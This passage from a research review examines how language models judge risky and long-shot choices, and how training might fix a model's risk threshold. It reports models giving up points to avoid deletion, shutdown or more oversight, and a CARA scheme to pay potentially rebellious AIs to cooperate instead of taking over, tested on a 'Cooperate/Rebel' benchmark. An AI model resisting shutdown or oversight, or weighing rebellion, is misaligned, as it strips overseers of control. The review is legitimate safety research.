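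No model changed from clearly risk-averse in one condition to clearly risk-seeking in another. Sun and colleagues found similar stability when they compared six models on drone, triage and investment tasks. The models' order from most to least cautious stayed steady across tasks, except for Grok 4, which was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. Each model first rated how dangerous a situation was and then chose one of five actions, from cautious to bold. Comparing choices at the same perceived danger separates a model's attitude to risk from its reading of the situation.

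A stable order helps someone choose between models, but it does not determine any model's threshold. The order could stay the same even if every model became far more cautious in triage. The order was not stable on a second measure, which was how sharply the models' choices changed as the perceived danger rose.

### Points against a penalty

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) tests how models weigh points against things that might matter to an AI. The model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions of the game, picking 3 also brings a penalty, such as deletion, shutdown, more human oversight or the loss of computing power. In a sixth, picking 2 earns free time instead. The penalty or reward has a strength from 0 to 10, and the model plays 50 times at each strength. A model that weighs points against deletion should pick 3 when the threat is mild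 and a lower number when it is severe.

Eight models and six categories make 48 model-category pairs. The strength had a statistically significant effect on the choice in 23 of them. The paper counts 15 pairs with a switching point between 0 and 10, though its detailed results list 16. It judges only five pairs coherent and finds no trade-off in 26.

The count of five coherent pairs is probably too low. A pair counted as coherent only if the model's choices moved in the same direction at every step, so one stray answer in 50 could disqualify it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from always taking the third point to never taking it as the loss of computing power grew, with a switching point of 1.42, but the paper still classed this as a weak trade-off. The 26 pairs with no trade-off are stronger evidence against a general threshold. Claude Opus 4.1, for instance, gave up the point to avoid even mild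 threats of deletion but showed no significant response in the other five categories.

The game mostly varies how bad the penalty is rather than how likely it is. Deletion is a partial exception because Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck read its scale as a probability. On that reading, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the risk until deletion was about 50% likely, while Opus 4.1 refused even a 10% risk. Both probabilities are far higher than those in long-shot bets.

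### Money and lives on one scale

If a model places money, lives and everything else on a single scale of value, its thresholds in different domains should be consistent with each other. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models from 2024 and earlier for such a scale. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from "You receive $500,000" to a 10% fall in global poverty, and repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred. For each model, they then estimated an average utility and a degree of random variation for every outcome, to match how often the model preferred that outcome to others.

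The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes violated transitivity. Larger models also valued a lottery closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. So the same scale could mostly rank both sums of money and world events. But *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* shows that a model's rankings can be nearly consistent even when the strengths of its preferences don't fit one scale.

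The researchers also estimated exchange rates between goods. The utility of N units of a good usually followed a logarithmic curve, a ln(N) + b, with different constants for each good. From these curves they calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, though the model might deny this preference if asked directly.

An expected-utility chooser with such a curve would be extraordinarily cautious about lives. Suppose it can save 10 people for certain, or take a chance of saving a million and otherwise save one. The constants a and b cancel, so it accepts the gamble only if the chance is at least

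ln(10) / ln(1,000,000) = 1/6.

A chooser who counts every life equally would accept a chance of about 1 in 111,000. Because the constants cancel, the threshold of one in six would be the same for American lives, Japanese lives or any other good with a logarithmic curve. Exchange rates affect the threshold only when a bet trades one good for another. But the curve can't describe a long shot that saves nobody if it fails, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

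The exchange rates depend on the model's task. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities barely changed when they translated the questions, added typing errors or placed them among software logs. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) varied the task instead. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The order of the broad categories stayed the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed by a median factor of 2.47.

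For a decision-maker who values each life equally, the same shift in the exchange rate between money and lives could change a threshold of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 400 or 1 in 2,500. That is a large change for anyone setting a safety budget, but it is small compared with the differences between decision rules, whose thresholds for the same bet can differ by a factor of millions.

A fitted utility may also fail to predict behaviour outside these comparisons. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) told models that the quality of their work would decide whether an outcome happened. Models did not produce better work for outcomes with higher utilities, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives made no difference. The result would be the same if a model already did its best on every task or didn't believe the promise. Either way, a utility scale fitted to choices is weak evidence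 about how hard a model will work for an outcome.

### One test of a single floor

A model that applies one probability floor to everything must treat a one-in-a-million danger and a one-in-a-million prize alike. Ordinary safety practice takes such dangers seriously. Airlines train pilots to handle engine failure, even though it causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, and hardly anyone considers the training a waste.

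A researcher could test for a single probability floor by asking a model whether to spend $10 on a part that removes a one-in-a-million chance of a machine killing its operator. A separate prompt could offer the model either $10 or a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning $20 million. A model whose floor is above one in a million should refuse both the part and the ticket. If it buys the part but refuses the ticket, it doesn't apply such a floor uniformly. It might still be coherent, because it may value a life at more than $10 million and have little use for $20 million.

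The part has to remove the risk completely. A discounter who ignores chances below one in a million would still care about reducing a 10% risk by one in a million, because 10% is well above the cutoff. The machine should also run only once, because repeated small risks can add up to one above the cutoff.

A stricter version would involve lives in both options. The model could spend the same sum either to remove a one-in-a-million risk that 1,000 people will die or to fund a treatment with a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1,000 people who would otherwise die. Since the odds and the number of lives are equal, a model that accepts only the first must be responding to something else, such as the difference between preventing a disaster and attempting a rescue. Researchers do not appear to have run either version.

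### Should thresholds vary?

The case for uniform thresholds is that nobody can test a model in every situation in which it will be used. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the more a model's attitude depends on context, the less one can infer from a benchmark about its behaviour elsewhere. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol did not follow expected value when it managed a pension, but someone who had tested it only in the other 20 conditions would have concluded that it always does.

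Some differences between domains would also be hard to defend. For example, a model would violate the dominance principle if it valued a sum of money and the GPU cores that money buys equally, but required better odds for one than for the other.

The right amount of caution depends on the job. Following expected value is sensible in a game where the only aim is to collect points. But a pension fund owes fixed payments, so a shortfall can mean cuts for retirees, while a surplus does them much less good. A manager who gave gains and losses equal weight would serve them badly. People also differ in how much risk they want to take, and an assistant that always follows expected value will take risks that a cautious client doesn't want.

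Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, consider how developers might match an AI's attitude toward risk with its user's, and what limits they should set. Without limits, an AI that matches a reckless user will be reckless too, and may harm other people.

Safety may also be a reason to want different thresholds. A farmer could reasonably want an AI to be risk-neutral about crops, while everyone else would prefer it to be very cautious about gambles that might increase its own power. Opus 5 comes fairly close to this combination, but Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise and took the gamble when it offered more autonomy on average.

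The case for variation seems stronger the better testers can learn its pattern. Every scenario that moved Opus made it more cautious, so a test with bare numbers gives a rough upper limit on its boldness. Stories made Llama 4 Maverick bolder, so for that model the same test gives a lower limit. Testers can't tell from either limit how far a new scenario will move the model, and Opus's shifts ranged from almost nothing to nearly the whole distance between risk neutrality and the worst outcome. For now, anyone who wants to know a model's threshold for pensions has to test it on pensions at the odds the fund will face.

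## When a model refuses a long shot, what is it doing?

A model may keep a sure $10 instead of taking the one-in-a-million ticket for $20 million for several reasons. Its utility may be bounded, so that $20 million is worth hardly more to it than a far smaller sum. It may treat a one-in-a-million chance as zero. It may assign a low probability to the prize being paid. It may repeat the usual answer to a famous puzzle that the question resembles, such as Pascal's mugging. Or it may turn down every gamble, whatever the odds and the prize.

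A single refusal fits all five explanations. They predict different results when a researcher varies the odds, payoff, cost and wording one at a time:

| Explanation | Better stated odds | Larger payoff | Lower cost | New wording or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded utility | Model accepts above a threshold | Helps at first, then stops helping | Threshold falls | No effect |
| Small-probability discounting | Model accepts above a cutoff | No effect below the cutoff | Cutoff stays the same | No effect |
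| Disbelief in the offer | Helps, but even 100% may not be enough | Refusal becomes more likely | Helps if the cost falls far enough | Refusal disappears once the model can see the draw and the money |
| Recognition of a puzzle | No effect | No effect | No effect | Refusal disappears when the story is unfamiliar |
| Blanket refusal | No effect | No effect | No effect | Refusal continues in any story about a gamble |

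A researcher could apply the table to the refused ticket by first raising the chance of winning to 99%. Both a chooser with bounded utility and a discounter would now take the ticket. If the model still keeps the $10, the researcher could put a million numbered balls in a drum, let the model watch the draw, and have a bank hold the prize. If the model then accepts, that would suggest it had doubted the offer. If it refuses again, the researcher could present the same numbers as a choice between two seed varieties for a farm. A model that had refused only because it recognised a puzzle should now accept the gamble, but one that refuses all gambles should still decline.

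Suppose instead that the model accepts at 99% and keeps accepting until the chance falls below 1 in 10,000. The researcher could then cut the cost from $10 to $1. The threshold would stay at 1 in 10,000 under discounting but fall to about 1 in 100,000 under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), just as it falls from about 9.5% to about 1% for the CARA chooser with a = 0.01.

A threshold that falls as the cost falls does not prove that utility has a ceiling, because logarithmic utility produces the same pattern. Raising the prize from $20 million to $20 billion would help distinguish the two. For a $10 bet, the threshold of a logarithmic chooser with $10,000 would fall from about 1 in 7,600 to about 1 in 14,500, while that of a CARA chooser, whose utility has a ceiling, would not change.

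No one appears to have run this series of tests on a language model. The evidence on each explanation comes from other tasks, nearly all of which use ordinary odds.

### When the model gives no answer

Claude Opus 5.5 comes closest to a blanket refusal. In the autonomy scenario from Mikaelson and colleagues, it declined to answer on 89% of calls when the gamble came first in the prompt, and on 1% when the sure option came first. The odds and payoffs were the same in both orders.

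It also declined 70% of calls in the scenarios about an AI's own situation and 33% in those about people. Even with gambles that had no story, it declined up to a third of calls in some conditions, and neither the expected value nor the gap between the payoffs explained which ones. On the same prompts, the older Opus 5 declined none of 17,750 calls.

These refusals may come from a safety filter rather than the model. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback*, separate safety classifiers can decline a request to Opus 5.5 before the model writes anything. The user then receives a refusal code, sometimes without a category. Mikaelson and colleagues likewise attribute the refusals to a safety filter that gave no reason.

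One trigger Anthropic lists is a prompt that tells the model to write its reasoning in a marked section before it answers, as some of the study's prompts did. This may have caused refusals, but it does not explain why swapping the two options, which leaves the request for reasoning unchanged, moved the refusal rate from 1% to 89%. Anthropic also has a named category for such refusals, and that category should have appeared with the code.

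Whatever its cause, a refusal is missing data, because it contains no choice between the two options. Counting refusals as cautious choices would create a spurious threshold. In the autonomy scenario, where the two refusal rates average 45%, the pooled share of "sure" answers would be at least 45% however poor the sure option was.

If the refusals are dropped, about 90% of the remaining answers would come from prompts that put the sure option first, so any preference for the first option would distort the result. A researcher also cannot assume that the model would have answered the declined questions the same way as the others. If a model takes the sure option on 40% of calls, gambles on 27% and declines 33%, its true share of sure choices could be anywhere from 40% to 73%. That range includes 50%, so it is unclear which option the model prefers. Mikaelson and colleagues were therefore right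 to leave Opus 5.5 out of their analysis.

When refusals are less common, researchers can report how much they affect the results. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, excludes refusals and gives their exact number for each model and condition. It then repeats the analysis with each missing answer replaced by the most common answer to that question. In the coin-game study by Huang and colleagues, about 3.3% of runs ended in refusal. That is too few to have much effect on a median over 10 or 30 runs, unless the refusals were concentrated in a few models.

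Refusals are often concentrated in particular models and question formats. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown and loss of memory, using five question formats. All eight had passed an earlier 50-question check for refusals. In the main study, 92.3% of answers were usable when the format described intensity in words, but only 71.9% when it asked for an exchange rate between outcomes. Three models, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. A study of long-shot thresholds could have the same problem, and an average over the models that answered would describe only those willing to discuss such bets.

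### Recognising a famous puzzle

Models sometimes respond to the form of a familiar puzzle instead of its content. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The answer is that Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain.

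Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 84.9% of the real riddles but only 50.7% of the altered ones. About nine in ten of their errors on the altered riddles came from inventing a trick that wasn't there. A group of 100 people solved 50.5% of the real riddles and 80.5% of the altered ones.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Models did better on riddles they could recite, but worse on altered versions of those riddles. This makes recall a more likely explanation for the errors than a general weakness at simple questions. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of error in eleven models, which confidently repeated memorised solutions to logic puzzles after a change had made those solutions wrong.

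None of the models in the riddle study used extended reasoning, and a model that reasons at length before answering might make far fewer of these errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall accuracy, and its accuracy fell the least on the altered riddles.

A model that refuses Pascal's mugging may be recalling what others have written about it. The stranger in *Pascal's Mugging* claims "magic powers from outside the Matrix", an easily recognised phrase, and many writers have discussed why one should not pay. The St. Petersburg game is even better known. Recognition could explain why many models bid a small sum for the full game but the full expected value for the shorter version, although Huang and colleagues leave the cause open.

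The riddle method would work for long shots too. A researcher could keep the mugger's wording but make the offer a good one. For example, the stranger might ask for five dollars, mention magic powers, and hand over a banker's cheque for $50 before taking the money. A model that refuses and warns about tiny probabilities is responding to the wording, since the offer no longer involves a tiny probability. The same model might accept a one-in-a-million bet in a plain story about seeds.

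However, if a model changes its answer when the story changes, that does not show it recognised the puzzle. The new story may change what the payoffs are worth. For example, the payoffs may matter more in a story about a pension fund than in one about a token game, so a model with coherent values could refuse one gamble and accept the other. To test for recognition, the researcher has to change the details that make the puzzle recognisable while keeping the consequences the same.

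### Reasons in the model's own words

Another way to find out why a model refused is to read its reply. Mikaelson and colleagues did this for 13,538 choices of the option with the lower expected value. Two judge models labelled the replies. They were given the question, the reply, the choice and the correct expected values, but not the name of the model that had answered. A third judge settled most of their disagreements, and the researchers discarded the labels that remained in dispute.

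Miscalculation accounted for at most 5% of any model's departures from expected value, except in the GLM family, where it reached 11%. Older models more often set aside a correct calculation because of the story, notably GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.

In 82 replies that the first screening marked as wrong, mostly about the pension fund, the model had made a better calculation than the judges expected. Instead of taking a simple average, it computed, for example, the expected value of the fund after ten years of compound growth. In 53 of these replies, the model still chose the option with the higher expected value.

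All these choices were at even odds. If the same habits extend to long shots, an older model's refusal would depend more on the story than on the one-in-a-million odds. In that case, a newer model's refusal would be more surprising, because newer models more often follow the expected value they calculate.

Mikaelson and colleagues warn, though, that models' written explanations often fail to reflect how they reached a decision. Two replies from Claude Opus 5 to the pension question illustrate the problem. The model could take a guaranteed 5% a year for ten years or an even chance of 12% or 2%. In both replies, it correctly calculated that someone with logarithmic utility would value the gamble at about 6.9% a year, well above the guarantee, but it chose the guarantee in one and the gamble in the other.

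According to the cautious reply, retirees would suffer far more from a shortfall than they would gain from a surplus, and a suitable coefficient of relative risk aversion was about 5. At that level, the gamble is worth only about 3.7% a year, so the guarantee is better. In the bold reply, the gamble was worth 5.9% even with a coefficient of 10. That figure is correct for a single year's return, but over the whole decade the gamble would be worth about 2.8%.

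This error may have caused the model to gamble, or the model may have already favoured the gamble and produced a number to support it. The reply is consistent with both explanations. A researcher could distinguish them by supplying the correct figure in the prompt and asking again. If the model still gambled just as often, the calculation probably had not determined its choice.

### Copying people's biases

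A model might also refuse long shots because it imitates reports that people refuse them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) examined how reports of human behaviour affect the choices of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. Its four studies used invented currencies and coin flips, and none involved small probabilities.

In the first study, the models read a prompt about two currencies of exactly equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In the prompt, people preferred one currency to the other, for instance choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a sure amount and a lottery that paid 10 units of one currency or the other. When the sure amount was also 10 units, 37.5% of runs showed a bias towards the currency that people preferred. When the sure amount was 5 units, half the lottery's expected payoff, the share of biased runs fell to 17%.

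The second study changed the report to remove any evidence of a preference. In the new version, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were worth the same. The models still favoured Tenits about as strongly as before. In its explanations, GPT-4o always treated the report as a sign that people liked Tenits better.

The other two studies concerned *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Yechiam and Tarabeih measured it with coin flips that paid $6 on one side and cost a varying amount on the other. A loss-aversion score of 1 means equal weight, and a score of 2 means that losses count double. They told the models about a fictitious experiment in which people either avoided losses or sought gains:

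| Model | Score after reading that people avoid losses | Score after reading that people seek gains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22 to 1.26 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.74 | 0.93 to 0.94 |

It made almost no difference whether the experiment supposedly had 10,583 participants or 43. The models copied the result without allowing for how unreliable a small sample can be.

In the last study, the models read abstracts of real research that described loss aversion as a bias. GPT-4o's score was 1.79 after an abstract that reported strong loss aversion in people and 1.04 after one that reported almost none. Qwen's scores differed much less, at 1.17 and 1.05. With the full papers instead of the abstracts, GPT-4o's scores were 1.52 and 1.08. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on human biases can make models more biased, even when it presents the behaviour as a mistake.

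The experiments are good evidence that text in a prompt can shift a model's choices, but weaker evidence about where biases come from. The last study told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that acted like the people in the abstract may have been following instructions. Without an abstract, GPT-4o scored 1.09, which means it showed very little loss aversion even though its training data must have contained a great many descriptions of it.

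An experimenter who mentions how people behave risks causing a model to refuse long shots. If the prompt introduced the ticket with a remark about the foolishness of lotteries, the experiment would partly measure the effect of that remark. Newer models may be less suggestible. The sentences added to the token game, including a claim that most people choose the uncertain option, had almost no effect on three of the four newer models, at least in the 80% of versions that counted towards the result.

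### Doubting the offer

Disbelief is the only explanation in the table under which a larger prize can be a good reason to refuse. Consider a risk-neutral chooser who must give up $10 for a ticket with a stated chance of 1 in 1,000, and who trusts the host less as the promise grows:

| Promised prize | Chance that the host would pay | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | 90% | $18 |
| $20 million | 1 in 10,000 | $2 |
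| $20 billion | 1 in 100 million | $0.20 |

This chooser takes the ticket for $20,000 and refuses the one for $20 million. These choices violate monotonicity under the stated odds, but they are coherent given the chooser's belief that the larger prize is much less likely to be paid. A researcher who finds that a model turns down bigger prizes should therefore check what chance of payment the model assigns to each prize before calling its thresholds incoherent.

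Milder disbelief can look exactly like risk aversion. Suppose the chance that a host pays a promised sum x is proportional to x^(−k), with k between 0 and 1. To a risk-neutral chooser, the promise is then worth an amount proportional to

x × x^(−k) = x^(1−k),

which is the formula for constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient of k. GPT-5.6 Sol's choices in the $10 million coin flip fit a coefficient of about 0.6. They would fit equally well if the model were risk-neutral but thought a promise ten times as large was only a quarter as likely to be kept. Nothing suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol reasons this way, but its choices alone cannot rule it out.

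The economist Robin Hanson proposed a general rule of this kind in a comment on *Pascal's Mugging*. His *leverage penalty* reduces a claim's probability in proportion to how much the claim says one person can affect. If the mugger multiplies the number of lives at stake by 1,000, the claim becomes 1,000 times less likely, so the expected value of paying stays the same. Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could also apply to claims that are probable enough to take seriously. An engineer who sees a warning light at a dam above a large city may really be able to save thousands of people, and it would be a mistake to dismiss the light because few people are ever in that position.

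The philosopher William MacAskill gives a simpler reason for doubt, which is that one could hardly be confident that the stated tiny chance is real. If someone offers a 1-in-10-billion chance of a prize, the chance that the offer is a fraud, a misprint or a misunderstanding is far greater than that, so the stated figure is a poor guide to what the chooser should expect.

Doubt about the stated odds does not always favour refusal. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the printer made a mistake and the true odds are 1 in 1,000. That possibility alone adds a 1-in-a-billion chance of winning, ten times the stated probability, so the ticket becomes more attractive. Doubt justifies refusing only when the offer is more likely to be worse than it sounds. That is a reasonable assumption about a mugger, who gains by exaggerating, but a much less reasonable one about a regulated lottery.

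Doubt about the odds is also a weaker reason to refuse a bet at one in a million than at the far smaller probabilities in philosophical examples. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks, and contrasts these with a 10^−20 chance of a 10^40 payoff. With enough flights or lottery draws, someone can check a one-in-a-million figure against the record, but no record could confirm a probability of 10^−20.

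An AI agent that can run programs could check the $20 million ticket itself. The researcher might give it the code for the draw, let it simulate a few million tickets, and give it access to an account that holds the prize. In a second group of runs, the researcher would only state the same odds and payoff. If the model accepts the ticket only when it can check the draw and the account, disbelief explains its refusals in the second group. The agent might still suspect that the setting is a test and the money is imaginary, so the researcher would need to make the $10 and the prize equally real, or equally hypothetical, in both groups.

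## Can training give a model a chosen threshold?

Researchers have tried to train a particular risk attitude into language models mainly because of the proposal for risk-averse AIs mentioned earlier, which Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill published through Forethought in June 2026. They imagine an AI with unintended goals and a 50% chance of taking over the universe if it rebels. People would have to offer a risk-neutral AI more than half the universe's resources to make it cooperate instead, but a few hundred dollars would be enough for a sufficiently risk-averse one.

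Thornley and MacAskill recommend aiming for constant absolute risk aversion (CARA). Their running example has the same coefficient as the CARA chooser in the earlier tables, a = 0.01 per dollar. To this chooser, an even chance of $100 has an expected utility of

0.5 × (1 − exp(−1)) = 0.316,

which is also the utility of a sure $38. It therefore takes a sure $40 over the coin flip, although the flip's expected value is $50, but it takes the flip over a sure $37. It also accepts plainly good bets. A 75% chance of $600 is worth about $138 to it, so it would not settle for a sure $5.

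The same function gives the price of cooperation. Suppose the AI thinks that a rebellion has a probability p of winning an unlimited prize, and that people will pay a promised sum with probability q. To make cooperation the better choice, the promised sum must exceed

−ln(1 − p/q) / a.

| Chance that a rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Smallest offer that works |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | about $394 |
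| 50% | 90% | about $81 |
| 1% | 51% | about $2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 51% | about $0.0002 |
| 60% | 51% | none |

The first row is Thornley and MacAskill's own example, and they calculate that $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. This AI would give up a one-in-a-million chance of a successful rebellion for a fraction of a cent. The difficult cases are rebellions with a good chance of success, which may be why the experiments inspired by the proposal use ordinary probabilities.

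### Why CARA

One reason to choose CARA utility is that it has a ceiling. Without one, some prize would always be large enough to make rebellion worthwhile, however confident the AI was of being paid. Another reason is that a CARA chooser's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on its wealth, so the AI would not take bigger risks as its wages accumulated. This also makes training easier, because a developer can mark an answer right or wrong without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns, or whether it counts money paid to other copies of itself.

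But CARA limits only the utility of gains. With a = 0.01, losing $2,000 has a utility of about −485 million, while no gain can have a utility above 1. A 1-in-100-million chance of that loss therefore outweighs a near-certainty of unlimited wealth. A model that learned this function perfectly would ignore tiny chances of a fortune but let tiny chances of a large loss determine its choices.

Thornley and MacAskill describe the same problem in an AI that cares about paperclips. They warn that such an AI might disobey any instruction that slightly raised the risk of what it regarded as a catastrophe. They therefore advise against combining CARA with an unconstrained goal such as maximising human welfare, and think CARA fits better with following instructions within set limits.

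### Small prizes in training, astronomical prizes in testing

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Since no economy could pay such sums, they prompted the model to treat them as resources, so that $10^70, for example, buys 10^60 times as much as $10 billion buys today.

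The safe option, which they call "Cooperate", is the one that a CARA chooser with a = 0.01 would take. The risky option, "Rebel", has the higher expected value. In the newest version of the paper, dated 2 July 2026, Qwen3-8B chose to cooperate in about 2% of the astronomical cases before training. The share after training depended on the method:

| Training method | What it does | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
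|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains the model to reproduce worked CARA answers | about 70% |
| Tie training | Does the same, but with some questions where the best options are equally good | about 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | Trains the model to favour CARA answers over risk-neutral ones | 52% |
| Activation steering | Adds a pattern to the model's internal state while it works | 39% |

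The conference website has what appears to be an earlier abstract by Zhang and colleagues. It gives 65%, 67% and 46% for the first three methods and reports that steering performed poorly on Qwen. Both versions report similar effects in other sizes of Qwen and in Gemma and Llama models.

The effect is impressively large, especially since Qwen3-8B was the only model in which Mikaelson and colleagues found no risk aversion. But even the best versions chose to rebel in nearly a third of cases, which Zhang and colleagues say is too often for a reliable failsafe.

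The results cover huge payoffs but not tiny probabilities. In the benchmark question described earlier, the chances of winning are 86% and 78%. At a = 0.01, the possible loss of $70,000 matters so much that the sizes of the two prizes become irrelevant, so the CARA choice is the option with the smaller chance of losing. A model could get this question right by always choosing the likelier prize, without learning any particular threshold.

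If the trained models' choices are monotone, the results still have some bearing on long shots, because a model that turns down a 78% chance of an enormous prize would also turn down a one-in-a-million chance of it at the same cost. But a model that fails in nearly a third of the cases may be following several rules at once, and nobody has tested whether its choices stay monotone down to one in a million.

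### Training a character

Dhoot and colleagues tried to teach the same attitude without showing the model any correct answers. In September 2026 they wrote a "constitution", a list of 8 to 13 first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". The constitution also gives the CARA formula and the coefficient of 0.01, and requires the model to write out the calculation before choosing between gambles.

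Training starts with the model answering an open-ended question, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a 20% raise. A second copy of the model, which has the constitution in its prompt, then computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. Training adjusts the first copy's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the second's. After 500 rounds, the first copy should behave as though it had the constitution in its prompt. The 960 training questions include no menus of gambles with stated odds.

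Dhoot and colleagues trained four models on twelve versions of the constitution. The table shows how often each model, trained on the version that worked best for it, made the CARA choice at Zhang and colleagues' medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | After training | Untrained, with the constitution in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
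| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

All four models could follow the constitution when it was provided, but only the Gemma models learned it well enough to follow it when it wasn't. The Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens of training and then improved sharply, so a shorter experiment would have made the method appear to fail.

Statements of identity ("I am risk-averse") worked better on all four models than rules for particular situations ("Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control…"). Adding worked examples of gambles to the constitution usually made the results worse, especially for the Gemma models. This is a little worrying for anyone who wants to set an exact threshold, because those examples are the part of the constitution that shows where the threshold lies.

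### GPU hours, lives and a user's money

The trained caution carried over to some goods much more than to others. In Gemma-4-31B, the share of CARA choices rose from 23% to 81% when the stakes were GPU hours, but only from 21% to 26% when they were a user's money, and it stayed at 15% when they were lives. In Gemma-4-12B, the share rose for all three, from 19% to 75% for GPU hours, 23% to 57% for a user's money and 16% to 32% for lives.

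The low scores for a user's money may not be failures. The constitution limits the model's caution to the model's own resources. When the model acts for a user, it must follow the user's preferences, including a wish to maximise expected value. A model that gambled with a user's money could be following that instruction, although the benchmark would mark it wrong. The constitution also sets the coefficient per dollar but gives no dollar value for a life.

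Training on worked answers produced a different pattern. After tie training, Gemma-4-31B made the CARA choice in 81% of questions about a user's money, 54% of those about GPU hours and 35% of those about lives. The training method therefore affects both which goods a threshold applies to and how strongly the model holds it.

### Learning caution without the threshold

Dhoot and colleagues changed the benchmark's format in five ways to find out whether the models had learned only that format. They placed the decision inside a longer task, made the model choose through a software command, described the odds in words, or asked what share of a budget to put into a gamble. The fifth change was a calibration test with 64 gambles near the point where a CARA chooser with a = 0.01 would be indifferent. The table shows how often the trained models made the CARA choice.

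| Test | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision inside other work | 86% | 97% | 67% | 100% |
| Software command | 97% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Odds in words | 100% | 97% | 95% | 100% |
| Splitting a budget | 75% | 86% | 56% | 0% |
| Calibration | 97% | 98% | 59% | 0% |

In every calibration question, a chooser with a = 0.01 would slightly prefer the gamble, while a chooser with a = 0.1 would refuse it. For example, a question could offer a coin flip for $100 or a sure $35. The flip is worth $38 to the first chooser and about $7 to the second.

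Gemma-4-31B learned to be cautious but not when to accept a risk, and it refused all 64 gambles. It had the highest score of the four models on the original benchmark and perfect scores on the first three changed formats because the safer option was the right answer in all of them.

The budget test suggests how this happened. After training, Gemma-4-31B typically answered in two tokens and put nothing into the gamble. The untrained version, with the same constitution in its prompt, typically wrote 764 tokens, and it also got every calibration question right. Training seems to have given the model the preference for safety without the calculation that limits it. The trained model described itself as risk-averse in 99% of answers to a questionnaire, up from 51% before training, so the problem did not show in its self-description.

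A high calibration score proves much less than a low one. All four models scored 100% before training only because they favored gambles. A better test would offer the $100 coin flip against a sure $37 and then against a sure $39. A model with the intended threshold would choose the flip over $37 but take the $39. A model that always gambles or always plays safe would get one of the two choices wrong.

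The Qwen models come closest to passing such a test, since they did well both when the safe option was right and when the gamble was. In the budget test, Qwen3.8-27B typically put 16% of the money into the gamble, and the median of the correct answers was 13%. But an answer counted as correct if it was closer to the ideal share for a = 0.01 than to the ideal share for a = 0.1 or for a risk-neutral chooser, so the model's actual coefficient could still be some way from 0.01.

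Qwen3.8-27B did surprisingly well here, given that it scored only 39% on the original benchmark. This may be because the original prompt includes an instruction to think briefly and not to explain calculations. The changed formats had no such instruction, and the model typically wrote about 2,450 tokens in the budget test. If the instruction is the cause, the model's threshold depends on whether it has room to work out the answer. Running the original questions without the instruction would test this.

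No one has run a calibration test at long-shot odds, but the correct answers can be calculated. In one of the constitution's worked gambles, the model should take a sure $3,000 over a 10% chance of $100,000. With a = 0.01, that chance is worth $10.54, so the model should take it over a sure $10 but refuse it for a sure $11. The one-in-a-million ticket for $20 million is worth a hundredth of a cent, so a model with the intended threshold would give it up for one cent but keep it if the alternative were nothing.

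Training also had the side effect of making all four models more inclined to choose a smaller reward now over a larger one later. Their scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

### Training to a number

Ethical training can also move a model's threshold without anyone choosing where it ends up. The experiment with Mistral 7B showed that developers can change a model's attitude to risk unintentionally. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that the same kind of training systematically made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk.

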